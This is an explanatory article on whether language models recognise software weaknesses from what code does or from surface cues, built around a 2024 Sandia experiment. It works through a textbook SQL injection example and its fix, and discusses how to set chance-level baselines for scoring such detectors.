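# Do language models recognise software weaknesses from what code does, or from surface cues such as libraries and strings?

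## What it means to recognise a weakness in code

Vulnerability detection is the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. People have long searched by reading code and by running static analysis tools, which inspect source code without executing it. More recently, researchers have tried large language models, neural networks that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found 227 studies of this approach from January 2020 to June 2025.

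When a model gives a correct answer, it may have followed the data through the program, or it may have guessed from the presence of a database library. Pelofske, Urias and Liebrock (2024) raised this doubt about their own results at Sandia National Laboratories in *Automated Software Vulnerability Static Code Analysis Using Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Models*. Testing which of the two happened first requires a clear account of what the model is supposed to recognise.

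### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the CWE

Security specialists distinguish a type of flaw, called a weakness, from its instances, called vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities", and a vulnerability as a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit to do damage. For example, building a database query out of unchecked user input is a weakness. If a web shop's search page does this and lets a visitor read the customer table, the shop has a vulnerability. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive identifiers called CVE numbers, and Kaniewski and colleagues put the total for 2024 at more than 40,000.

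The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered catalogue of weakness types maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). One of them, CWE-89, is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. It ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

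CWE entries form a hierarchy. CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, sits below a broader entry for faulty data queries of any kind (CWE-943) and above a narrower one for SQL injection through a single Java library (CWE-564). A model that answers CWE-943 for an SQL injection is therefore correct but less specific, and whoever runs the test must decide beforehand how much credit to give that answer.

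### Three tasks under one name

In this literature, "detection" covers at least three tasks: classifying code as vulnerable or not, identifying the type of weakness, and locating the line that causes it. Kaniewski and colleagues treat the third as a separate step, localization. They also note that studies differ in the form of the question, with some requiring a yes or no answer, some testing for one given type, and others requiring a choice among many types.

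These differences matter because each form of the question gives the model different information. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) distinguishes three forms. In the first, the model receives a block of code with no hint and may answer "vulnerable", "not vulnerable" or abstain. In the second, it also receives a hint, such as an instruction to check whether the program uses memory after releasing it. In the third, it receives code known to be vulnerable and must return a ranked list of CWE types.

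This last form presupposes that the code has a weakness, so the model only has to name the type, and the general subject of the code may be enough for a good guess. A model could therefore do very well at naming types while being unable to tell vulnerable code from safe code. The hint, by contrast, gives the type and leaves the model to decide only whether the weakness is present.

### A vulnerable function and its repaired twin

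For example, the following Python function looks up the price of a book whose title a visitor has typed into a web page.

```python
import sqlite3

def find_price(db: sqlite3.Connection, request):
    title = request.args["title"]
    query = "SELECT price FROM books WHERE title = '" + title + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

If the visitor types `Dracula`, the database receives a query for the price of that book. Suppose instead that the visitor types `x' UNION SELECT password FROM users --`. The quotation mark after the `x` ends the title early, and the database treats the rest as further instructions. It looks for a book called "x", finds none, and then fetches passwords from another table. The two hyphens turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment, which keeps the query valid.

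MITRE's glossary describes the same course of events as a series of points in the code. The program takes in outside input, fails to check it properly, inserts it into a query string and sends the string to the database, which processes it. Even without an attacker, the query will break if a visitor searches for `Gulliver's Travels`, because the title contains an apostrophe.

The repaired twin changes two lines:

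```python
import sqlite3

def find_price(db: sqlite3.Connection, request):
    title = request.args["title"]
    query = "SELECT price FROM books WHERE title = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (title,)).fetchone()
```

This is a parameterised query. The programmer fixes the SQL text first, with a question mark as placeholder, and passes the title separately as a value. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, explains that this lets the database always distinguish code from data. The database now treats the hostile string from above as a book title, searches for it and finds no match.

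The two functions share nearly all their surface cues, which are features a reader can notice without working out what the code does. Both use the `sqlite3` library, the words `SELECT`, `FROM` and `WHERE`, the function names `find_price` and `execute`, and a value from a web request. They differ in a semantic feature, a fact about what the code does when it runs. Only the first function lets unchecked input reach the database as part of the query's code.

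The texts of the twins differ slightly, with plus signs around the title in one and a question mark in the other. A model could learn that a plus sign next to `SELECT` usually means the code is vulnerable, but that rule fails outside this pair. OWASP gives the example of a query to which the program appends either `ASC` or `DESC`, depending on a true-or-false setting. The plus sign is there, but the visitor can only choose between two harmless words. Conversely, a programmer can use a parameterised query and still paste raw input into its SQL text, which reintroduces the weakness. The plus sign is a cue that often accompanies the semantic feature, so a test has to vary the two separately to distinguish their effects.

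### Two accounts of a correct answer

Suppose a model is given the first function and answers "CWE-89". It may have worked out from the code's behaviour that the title comes from a visitor and goes into the query unchecked. Or it may have relied on surface cues. A database library and a partly built SQL string rule out most of the catalogue, and SQL injection is by far the best-known weakness among those that remain.

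A model that follows the data and a model that relies on surface cues should give the same answer for the vulnerable function, so that answer cannot distinguish them. Asking for the vulnerable line is only a limited help, because the line containing the SQL string is also the obvious guess. The repaired version is more informative, because a model that follows the data should find no SQL injection there, while one that relies on the shared cues should repeat its earlier answer.

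In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction, between the root cause of a vulnerability and the "functional patterns" that similar code shares. They predict that a model relying on such patterns should do well when the safe examples are unrelated functions, but that its performance should collapse when the safe examples are repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. A model can therefore score well on a test built from unrelated safe code without recognising root causes.

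The two accounts are best understood as the ends of a scale. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three imaginary models that are given the same program. The program reserves a buffer of ten characters, prints its size and then accesses a position beyond its end. Model A reacts to the print statement, which has nothing to do with the flaw. Model B recognises that a buffer and an access to it are a risky combination, but does not check whether the position is within bounds. Model C tracks the buffer's size and compares every access with it. All three may give the right answer on this program, but Model B will raise a false alarm once someone corrects the position.

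Much of the performance of real models may resemble Model B's. Steenhoek and colleagues compiled a list that links common C operations to the flaws they can cause. For example, it pairs `malloc`, which reserves memory, with memory leaks, `strcpy` with buffer overflows, and division with division by zero. They then counted such statements in several datasets. In Big-Vul, vulnerable functions contain 146 of them on average and the others contain 50. In D2A, a dataset that compares buggy functions with their corrected versions, the averages are 111.1 and 111.4. Counting these statements would therefore help to identify the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul, perhaps only because those functions tend to be longer, but would be useless in D2A. The D2A result is what one would expect if a typical repair leaves the risky operation in place and adds a check around it.

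Cues and semantics can also work together in a single answer. In the bookshop function, the cues might narrow the catalogue to a small candidate set, such as SQL injection, a hard-coded password and a database connection that the program never closes. Tracing the title into the query then singles out SQL injection. Human reviewers work in a similar way, and the approach is legitimate. A test needs to establish how much of its score a model could have achieved from the cues alone, and whether it scored any higher than that.

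### Where the distinction is hard to draw

For some weaknesses, the surface cue and the weakness are nearly the same thing. The standard example of the catalogue entry "Use of Inherently Dangerous Function" (CWE-242) is the C function `gets`, which copies input into a buffer without any limit on its length. There is no safe way to call it on input that others control. A model that identifies this weakness from the name `gets` is not taking a shortcut, because calling `gets` is the weakness.

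Weak cryptography and weak random numbers come close to this, but the function's purpose matters as well as its name. The entries "Use of Weak Hash" (CWE-328) and "Use of Insufficiently Random Values" (CWE-330) concern functions that are too weak for a given purpose. According to MITRE's glossary, a program needs far less randomness to pick a greeting message than to generate a cryptographic key, whereas a buffer overflow is wrong in any setting. The call to a simple random number generator is therefore most of the evidence, but a model that flags it as readily for the greeting as for the key has missed the part that depends on semantics.

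Weakness types such as CWE-242 cannot show whether a model relies on what code does or on surface cues, so a high score on them should not count as evidence for either. For random numbers, a fair comparison would keep the call the same and change how the program uses the result.

Function names are also difficult to classify. They are surface cues by the definition above, but programmers choose them to convey what functions do, and they are usually accurate. Knowing what each function does is necessary for recognising a weakness, but it is not sufficient. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes an experiment on memory leaks in which four detection methods received perfect specifications of the library functions involved. All four improved substantially, but RepoAudit with GPT-5.4, which runs on a language model, still missed 26 vulnerabilities, and CodeQL, a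 conventional analysis tool, missed 22, because they did not trace data and control through the program well enough.

It seems reasonable to judge a model's reliance on a name by what other information it had available. If the code calls `escape_quotes(title)` and the function's body is not available, relying on the name is the best anyone can do. But if the body is visible and returns the title unchanged, a model that still relies on the name has given a surface cue more weight than what the code does.

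### Two meanings of "context"

Researchers use the word "context" for two things that affect a test in opposite ways. Narrowing context is the set of cues in the code shown that rule out most weakness types without showing that any is present, such as the import of `sqlite3` in the example. Calling context is the code outside what is shown that determines which inputs can reach the function.

Whether an attacker can exploit a function may depend on the code that calls it. Suppose the bookshop function receives `title` as an argument from another function instead of reading the web request itself. The query is as fragile as before, but an attacker can exploit it if any caller passes on what a visitor typed, and cannot if every caller takes titles from a fixed list. MITRE's definition of *CWE-89* reflects this by including input from an "upstream component". More generally, *Large Language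 Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) points out that the properties that make code vulnerable may extend over several functions or files.

Context that narrows the possible answers makes guessing easier, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model understands the code. When a function is shown without the code that calls it, even a perfect reader may be unable to work out the correct answer. A wrong answer about an isolated function is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on surface cues.

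### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

Most results in this field are given as one of three percentages. Suppose a model checks 100 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable and 80 are safe. It flags 24 as vulnerable, correctly in 16 cases and wrongly in 8.

- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, here 16 out of 24, or 67%.
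- The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that the model flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare vulnerable code is. If the same model, with the same 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate, checks 1,000 functions of which 20 are vulnerable, it will flag 16 of the vulnerable functions and 98 safe ones, so its precision drops to 14%.

The same measures apply to a single weakness type, where the choice of test cases can completely hide a shortcut. Suppose a model answers "CWE-89" whenever code contains SQL. On a test of 10 functions with SQL injection and 90 with other weaknesses, none of which contain SQL, the model achieves 100% recall, 100% precision and a false-positive rate of zero for CWE-89. If the test also includes repaired versions of the 10 SQL functions, which still contain SQL, recall stays at 100% but precision falls to 50%, and the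 false-positive rate on the repaired versions is 100%.

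## The 2024 experiment that raised the question

In 2024, Pelofske and colleagues tested whether openly available language models could find weaknesses in C and C++ programs without extra training for the task. They showed five models 36 short programs and asked which CWE types each program contained, and on which lines. Most of the results were poor and a few were very good. The researchers could not tell what in the code had led the models to the correct answers.

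### The programs

The programs came from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a public collection for testing code analysis tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the collection in 2005. Black (2025), in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, counts more than 450,000 programs in it, most of them artificial examples of a page or two. The collection records the type and location of nearly all the flaws.

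Pelofske and colleagues hand-picked 36 programs, each 7 to 86 lines long, with a different CWE type and exactly one vulnerable line. They deleted all comments and removed or changed any name or string that gave away the weakness. For example, one program prints a visitor's input back onto a web page without checking it, a weakness called cross-site scripting. They changed the strings that referred to this weakness.

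The programs still contain ordinary surface cues. The web program loads `cgic.h`, a library for web forms, and prints HTML tags. The SQL injection program builds a query from pieces of SQL text. A third, which illustrates debugging code left active (CWE-489), has a variable called `debug` and prints the message "Move to debugging mode".

### The models and the prompt

The largest model, Llama-2-70b-chat, had 70 billion parameters. The other four, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Turdus and two versions of Zephyr, had about 7 billion each. All five date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models have long superseded them.

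The model was prompted to list every CWE type present in the code. For each one, it had to give the CWE number, the exact text of the vulnerable code and a short description, in a fixed format that a program could score. The prompt did not include the number of weaknesses, and an empty list was a valid answer.

A retrieval system added passages to the prompt, drawn from MITRE's descriptions of all 839 weaknesses then in the catalogue and from two books, one about the C language and one about software security. Such systems usually select the passages that most resemble the question. If the SQL text in a program caused the system to fetch the description of SQL injection, a surface cue had put the likely answer in the prompt. Pelofske and colleagues do not report which passages the system selected, so it is unknown whether this happened.

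Each model answered 100 times per program at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at a low temperature a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Together, the models produced 5,000 outputs per program and 180,000 in total.

The scorer could not read many outputs because they did not follow the format. Llama-2 produced between 410 and 997 readable outputs per 1,000, depending on the program, while zephyr-7b-beta produced between 11 and 324. The scores cover only readable outputs. Recall is the share of these outputs that include the right type, and precision is the share of all types named in them that are right.

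The recall and precision figures must reflect only the type of weakness, because Llama-2 reached a recall of 1.0 on one program without ever quoting the vulnerable line correctly. The paper's abstract incorrectly suggests that a perfect score also required the right line.

### Which types the models named

For every program, Pelofske and colleagues list the best of the 50 combinations of model and temperature. The five highest results all came from Llama-2:

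| Weakness | SARD case | Temperature | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | 149165 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1989 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 149241 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Access to files outside a permitted folder (CWE-22) | 1887 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.304 |
| Format string under outside control (CWE-134) | 149111 | 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.675 |

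The figures for SQL injection are uncertain because Pelofske and colleagues give different ones in their discussion. There, the same model at the same temperature has a recall of 0.928 and a precision of 0.709, with only 42% of outputs readable. They do not explain the difference, though both sets of figures are high compared with the experiment's other results.

The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than 100 correct answers would suggest, because at a temperature of 0.1 the repetitions are nearly copies of one answer. Llama-2 named the right type for the stack overflow in every output at that temperature, but in only about 31% of its readable outputs at the nine higher temperatures.

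No model named the right type at any temperature in 11 of the 36 cases, including wrongly scaled pointers, uncaught exceptions and temporary files with insecure permissions. In eight more, the best score came from a single correct output. For example, the best setting for a race condition in file access produced nine readable outputs, one of them correct.

The program with active debugging code is among the 11 failures. This counts against a simple version of the surface-cue account, because the code nearly spells out the name of the weakness and the retrieval system had the matching description. Pelofske and colleagues suggest that the models did well on weakness types common in internet text, and hence in their training data. If so, a cue helps only when it points to a type that the model readily names.

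### Right line, wrong type

The scoring program checked whether a model had named the right type of weakness and whether it had quoted the vulnerable line. A model that had traced the flaw should usually get both right. The following table shows how many of Llama-2's 1,000 outputs per program got each right, across all temperatures. The type counts are approximate because they come from multiplying recall by the number of readable outputs.

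| Weakness | SARD case | Right type | Right line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, general (CWE-74) | 1494 | 0 | 950 |
| Memory buffer error, general (CWE-119) | 313 | 1 | 941 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | 149165 | 358 | 627 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1989 | 504 | 403 |
| Format string under outside control (CWE-134) | 149111 | 391 | 59 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 149241 | 766 | 0 |
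| Access to files outside a permitted folder (CWE-22) | 1887 | 623 | 0 |

Case 1494 is the clearest example of a model picking the right line but the wrong type of weakness. The program has 12 lines, so a random pick would be right about 83 times in 1,000. Llama-2 was right 950 times, but in 860 outputs it named CWE-123, a memory weakness that lets an attacker write any value to any location. The actual weakness is a failure to neutralise special characters before passing text to another component. The model may have recognised that the line was dangerous but misidentified the weakness, or the line may simply have stood out in such a short program.

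A model that guesses from the general subject of the code should show the opposite pattern, naming the right type but the wrong line. Turdus showed this pattern on the SQL injection program, where it named the right type in 76% of its readable outputs, or about 272 times, but quoted the vulnerable line correctly and on its own only three times.

However, an answer counted as correct only if it quoted the exact text of the line, ignoring extra spaces. In the command injection program that line is `if (system(command) < 0)`, so a model that quoted only `system(command)` would have failed. Some of the zeros in the table may therefore reflect inexact copying. A later test could avoid this by numbering the lines and asking for the number.

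### Right answer, wrong explanation

Some outputs gave the right type and the right line but explained them wrongly. Case 500843 is a null pointer dereference, in which a program follows a pointer that may point to nothing. Its essential lines are:

```cpp
first = first->nextArgument();
if (first)
    first = first->next();
first->str();
```

The program checks `first` once, but the last line runs even if `first` is null. Zephyr-7b-alpha correctly answered CWE-476 and quoted the last line. It then described a format string attack, in which `str` might return a string with harmful formatting instructions. In one output, Turdus gave the same correct answer and warned of a buffer overflow. In another, it mentioned a null pointer and division by zero.

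The stack overflow program produced a similar mismatch. It writes an exclamation mark to a random position between 127 and 382 in a buffer that ends at position 255. One Llama-2 output gave the right type and line but attributed the flaw to a weak random number generator. The program's `getRand` function reads from the operating system's source of secure random numbers, so the explanation seems to be based on the function's name.

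These examples show that a model can identify the type and line of a flaw correctly without explaining it correctly. They do not show how often this happens, because Pelofske and colleagues selected them by hand and did not score the explanations. Their grading was also informal. They fault one Llama-2 explanation for mentioning a function `f` that they say is not in the code, but their program listing contains it.

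A wrong explanation is also only limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. The required format put the CWE number first and the description last. Language models generate text in order, so the model chose a weakness type before it wrote the explanation. The explanation may be a justification made up afterwards, however the model arrived at the number.

### Favourite wrong answers

Each model tended to repeat a few wrong types. For Llama-2, CWE-123 was the most frequent wrong answer on 18 of the 36 programs, including one whose weakness was an uncaught exception. For Mistral, CWE-124 (writing before the start of a buffer) was the most frequent wrong answer on 17.

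For the program with active debugging code, which contains no SQL and no database, Turdus named SQL injection 198 times, or in about 39% of its readable outputs. Its 76% on the real SQL injection therefore looks less impressive, because some of those answers may come from a general tendency to name a famous weakness.

Other answers were marked wrong mainly because of the labels. In case 1645, the program inserts a user's text into a shell command and runs it with `system`. SARD labels this CWE-20, improper input validation. Llama-2 answered CWE-78, command injection, 395 times, and Turdus 437 times. That answer describes the flaw more precisely than the label does, but the scoring counted it as an error.

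The labels are reversed in case 149241. This program also runs a command with `system`, but the expected answer is CWE-78, and Llama-2's most frequent "wrong" answer was CWE-20, which it gave 715 times. A model that named both types whenever `system` appeared would score a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.5 on either program. Llama-2 got those same scores on case 149241 at its best temperature.

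SARD's labels may also be incomplete. Black warns that SARD programs can have weaknesses beyond the intended one, and that NIST found it was rarely worth the effort to review each program thoroughly. If a model reported one of these extra weaknesses, it would have been counted as a false positive and lowered the model's precision.

### The doubt about narrowing context

Pelofske and colleagues took the successes as a sign that the models had some ability to identify weaknesses. They thought the models might have learned the necessary semantic connections for at least some types of weakness. But they admitted that they did not know which details of the code the models used. A program's libraries, or strings such as SQL queries, might rule out so many types that "random guessing among those feasible candidates" would explain part of the score.

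One case in the experiment fits well with the suspicion that models rely on surface cues. Case 2015 encrypts data with the OpenSSL library but uses an all-zero starting value where an unpredictable one is needed (CWE-329). Llama-2's most frequent wrong answer, given 357 times, was CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. The library name would be enough to suggest cryptography, and CWE-327 is a natural guess from there. But the example is ambiguous, because the program also uses Blowfish, an old cipher that many reviewers would criticise.

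The models' most common wrong answers fit less well with the idea that they guessed among feasible candidates, since a model that names SQL injection for a program without SQL is not doing that. If the models were guessing, their guesses were far from random and depended on both the code and a tendency to give certain answers. An estimate of how much guessing contributed would have to allow for both.

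Pelofske and colleagues left the question to future research. They thought answering it would require explainability methods, which try to identify the parts of an input that determine a model's output, and they considered such work essential before anyone used these models to check production software. Researchers can also change the code in a controlled way and see whether the model's answer changes, which requires no access to its internals.

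### Why the design could not settle it

All 36 programs contained a weakness, so the experiment could not test whether the models raise false alarms on safe code. The high false-positive rate that Pelofske and colleagues report refers to cases where the models named wrong weakness types for vulnerable programs. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether a model was answering "CWE-89" whenever code contained SQL.

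Corrected versions of the flawed programs would have helped, and SARD could have supplied some. Black notes that many of its flawed programs have one, intended for measuring false alarms. NIST's *C Test Suite for Source Code Analyzer*, a set of corrected programs within SARD, includes a program that passes a user's data to `system` only after checking it strictly.

The experiment also had only one program for each type. Llama-2's success on case 1989 might mean that it could recognise SQL injection in general, or only that this program made the answer obvious. Repeating the question thousands of times does not show which explanation is right, because it only measures how much a model's answers vary on the same 36 programs.

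The experiment also did not vary any cue while keeping the weakness the same. Removing comments and telltale names was a sensible precaution, but every model received only the cleaned version of each program. The results therefore cannot show how much the answers depended on the words that remained, such as `system`, `cgic.h` or the SQL text.

The models could also have remembered some of these programs and their labels from training. SARD is public, and Black explains that NIST never removes or alters a program once it is in the collection. Pelofske and colleagues did not test for this, and deleting comments would not necessarily prevent a model from recognising the code.

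Replacing the five models with current ones would not fix the experiment's design. A model that named all 36 types correctly would be far more useful than Llama-2, but it might still have relied on surface cues or remembered the programs.

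## Setting the chance level for naming a weakness type

A chance level is the score expected from a stated guessing rule that lacks the ability being tested. Pelofske and colleagues concluded that some of their models beat random sampling. That is easy to do, because a random pick from the 839 types then in the catalogue is right about once in 839 attempts, and a model that only noticed some SQL could do far better. The choice of guessing rule therefore determines which claim is tested, from "the answers are not random" to "the model uses more than surface cues".

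### Guessing without reading the code

A random guess from a catalogue of K types is correct with probability 1/K, which is 0.12% for 839 types. A score above that level shows only that the answers are not uniformly random, since someone who named a well-known weakness every time might also exceed it.

If a model may name m different types out of K and only one has to be right, the chance level is m/K. Five answers give 0.6% for the full catalogue and 10% for a list of 50 types. Pelofske and colleagues set no limit on the number of answers. At its best setting, Llama-2 named the right type for a program with a hard-coded password in 24% of its outputs, but only 5.6% of the types it named were right, which implies about 4.3 types per output. That many random guesses from the full catalogue would include the right type about 0.5% of the time. Precision corrects for extra answers, because random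 guesses have an average precision of 1/K however many there are.

Kaniewski and colleagues note that a few types dominate real datasets, while most appear rarely, often only once or twice. Someone who always names the most common type scores that type's share of the test, or max p(t), where p(t) is the share of type t. Someone who guesses at random in proportion to each type's frequency scores the sum of p(t)² on average, which is never higher than max p(t).

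*Calibration Without Comprehension* includes a test set of 103 vulnerable code samples from the Linux kernel, all from 2025, which fall into five broad CWE families. The largest, CWE-664 (improper control of a resource through its lifetime), makes up 60.2% of the samples. Picking a family at random would score 20% if each were equally likely and 40.4% if each were picked in proportion to its frequency. Always answering CWE-664 would score 60.2%.

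No single-answer strategy that ignores the code can be expected to score higher than always naming the most common weakness type. A clearly higher score therefore shows that the model is using relevant information in the code, but it doesn't show which features the model uses.

### Guessing from the narrowing context

If surface cues narrow the catalogue to k candidates and the model picks one at random, its chance level is 1/k. In the bookshop function, the database library and the SQL string might narrow the catalogue to four candidates: SQL injection, a hard-coded password, an unclosed database connection and error messages that leak database details. The chance level would then be 25%, about 210 times the level for the whole catalogue.

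Narrowing can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one of 839 equally likely types takes log₂ 839, or 9.7 bits, and singling out one of four takes 2 bits. The cues in the bookshop function therefore supply 7.7 of the 9.7 bits, leaving 2 bits to come from tracing the title into the query.

A clever guesser would not treat the four candidates as equally likely. The best possible guess from context alone is the commonest type in each context, and its expected score is the average over contexts c of the highest probability that any type has there:

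Σ P(c) × max P(t | c)

The following invented test of 100 programs shows how much this matters.

| Surface cue | Programs | Candidate types | Commonest type | Programs with that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL text | 20 | 4 | SQL injection | 14 |
| Call to `system` | 20 | 2 | Command injection | 15 |
| Memory copying | 60 | 8 | Stack-based buffer overflow | 24 |

Always answering "stack-based buffer overflow" would score 24%, and picking at random among the candidates for each cue would score 22.5%. Naming the most common type for each cue would score 53% (14 + 15 + 24). A model that scored 45% would be well above the first two figures but below what is possible using only the three surface cues.

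The probabilities have to come from programs outside the test. The Sandia experiment had one program per type, and almost every program had a unique set of cues, so applying the formula to the test programs themselves would return a meaningless 100%. A score above a properly estimated chance level shows only that the model used more than the listed cues, and it may have used cues that nobody listed.

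In a related task, naming the weakness type from a written description of a vulnerability, word counts can often be enough. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026), a classifier that counted words and word pairs named the right type for 84.9% of 27,780 descriptions, compared with 87.4% for a small language model trained on the same data. Descriptions often contain keywords that indicate the type, so accuracy on source code may be quite different.

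### Fixing the candidate set in advance

Whether a model beats chance can depend on the number of candidate types. A score of 40% is above the chance level for four candidates (25%) but below the level for two (50%). Someone who has already seen the score could easily, without meaning to, find reasons to include or exclude a type.

Testers should therefore fix the set of possible types before they run the model. One way is to strip each program down to its imports, function names and strings, then ask independent raters who do not know the label to list every type that remains possible. The raters should not see the full code, because they might rule out types by tracing the data. The chance level would then reflect some ability to work out what the code does, which it should exclude.

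Another way to choose the candidate types is to train a classifier on only the imports and strings of other programs, and keep the types it rates most probable until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%. This is easier to reproduce, but a weak classifier will leave too many candidates, which lowers the chance level and makes the language model look better than it is.

When programs have different numbers of candidate weakness types (k), the chance level is the average of 1/k, not 1 divided by the average k. If one program has one candidate and another has nine, a random guesser is certain to be right about the first and has a 1 in 9 chance on the second, so the chance level is 56%. Dividing 1 by the average k, which is five, would wrongly give 20%.

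It also helps to report the break-even size, which is the number of candidate weakness types at which random guessing would match the model's score. It equals 1 divided by the score, so a score of 40% gives 2.5. Readers can then conclude that the model beat random guessing among the candidates the cues leave only if they think the cues usually leave more than 2.5.

### The model's own habits

Models give some answers more often than others, so a model may name a weakness type regardless of the code. The chance level for a type is therefore its habit rate, which is how often the model names that type for programs that do not have it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of what language models infer from their training data, uses a similar baseline, the probability that the model gives the target answer regardless of the prompt.

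The results for Turdus, one of the 7-billion-parameter models in the Sandia experiment, show why this matters. On the program with a null pointer dereference, it named the right type, CWE-476, in 22% of its readable outputs. That is about 190 times the chance level for uniform guessing. But it named CWE-476 even more often for some programs with other weaknesses:

| Actual weakness | Outputs naming CWE-476 | Readable outputs | Rate |
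|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | about 124 | 554 | 22% |
| Race condition in file access (CWE-367) | 257 | 647 | 40% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 228 | 532 | 43% |
| Access to files outside a permitted folder (CWE-22) | 344 | 577 | 60% |

Pelofske and colleagues do not report the habit rates, which are their counts of wrong answers divided by the number of readable outputs. They list only the most frequent wrong type for each program, so their counts give only a range for the CWE-476 average. Across the 35 programs with other labels, Turdus named CWE-476 in at least 10% and at most 32% of readable outputs. Its rate on the program labelled CWE-476 was 22%, which is within that range, so there is no evidence that it recognised the null pointer.

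The same calculation casts doubt on the experiment's best result, Llama-2's perfect score for stack-based buffer overflow at the lowest temperature. Over all ten temperatures, Llama-2 named that weakness in 39% of readable outputs for the program labelled with it, and in 41% for a program labelled with a memory leak. The counts are not broken down by temperature, so the perfect score may still reflect some recognition. Testing this would require Llama-2's answers for the memory leak program at the lowest temperature.

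Turdus did better on SQL injection, naming it about twice as often for the right program (76%) as for the debugging program without SQL (39%). The presence of SQL, or of the weakness itself, apparently affected its answers.

Incomplete labels can make habit rates too high. A program that allocates memory without checking whether the allocation succeeded may contain a null pointer dereference even if its label doesn't list one. Testers should therefore measure the habit rate for a weakness type on programs that someone has checked for that type.

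A model can also achieve nearly perfect recall by flagging almost every program, whether or not it is vulnerable. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-8B on 2,740 programs from an OWASP benchmark. The model flagged almost every program that contained SQL injection, but it also flagged 99.1% of the safe programs in that category and all the safe programs in the command injection category.

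### Shuffling the labels

Label permutation measures the effect of a model's answering habits on a whole test. The tester keeps the model's answers, randomly reassigns the correct labels among the programs, and recalculates the score. Repeating this several thousand times shows what the model would score if its answers were unrelated to the particular programs. If only 1% of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, habits and label frequencies are unlikely to explain the real score.

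If the model gives one answer per program, the average shuffled score is the sum of p(t) × q(t) over all types, where p(t) is the share of programs with type t and q(t) is the share of answers that name it. The score is therefore higher when the model tends to name the most common types. If all K types on the list are equally common and the model always answers from the list, the sum is 1/K regardless of which types the model favours.

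*Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?*, by Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues, used such a balanced test. It gave three models a list of eight weakness types and 800 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 100 for each type. The models named the right type for 16.0% to 16.9% of the functions, compared with a chance level of 12.5%. If the 800 functions are independent, random guessing would exceed 14.8% only about once in 40 tests, so the models probably did slightly better than chance. Llama 3 strongly favoured CWE-20 and CWE-119 regardless of the code, and no model answered CWE-787, which was correct for 100 functions.

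A stricter version shuffles labels only among programs that share the same surface cues, such as SQL text. Recognising that a program concerns databases then no longer raises the real score above the shuffled ones. This tests whether the model can distinguish between weakness types within each group of similar programs, provided that each group includes several types.

### Reporting the best of many settings

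Each of the Sandia experiment's top scores is the best of 50 settings, so some of them will be high by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t settings with the best of t random guessers, and give a formula for the expected accuracy on n questions:

(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The difference in brackets is therefore the probability that the best guesser gets exactly k right.

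Taking the best of several scores raises the level expected from guessing, and the effect is large for small tests. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a single guesser scores 50% on average, but the best of ten averages 57.5%. If surface cues narrow each answer to five candidates, a guesser has a 20% chance of being right each time, and the best of 50 such guessers will average about 29% on 100 questions. A reported best score of 28% among 50 models would therefore be no evidence of any ability beyond guessing among the five.

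Yauney and Mimno applied their stronger baseline to six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the stronger baseline.

The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, but runs of the same model at ten temperatures are not, so a baseline for 50 independent guessers may be somewhat too strict for the Sandia experiment. It is cleaner to choose the setting on one group of programs and report its score on another, because the ordinary chance level then applies.

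### Repeated and missing answers

The 100 trials in the previous example must be independent too. Answers about the same program are not independent, because whatever makes one right or wrong also affects the others. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of answers, m the number per program and r the correlation between answers about the same program. With 36 programs, 100 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,600 answers are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. Someone who shuffles labels should likewise move all answers about a program together.

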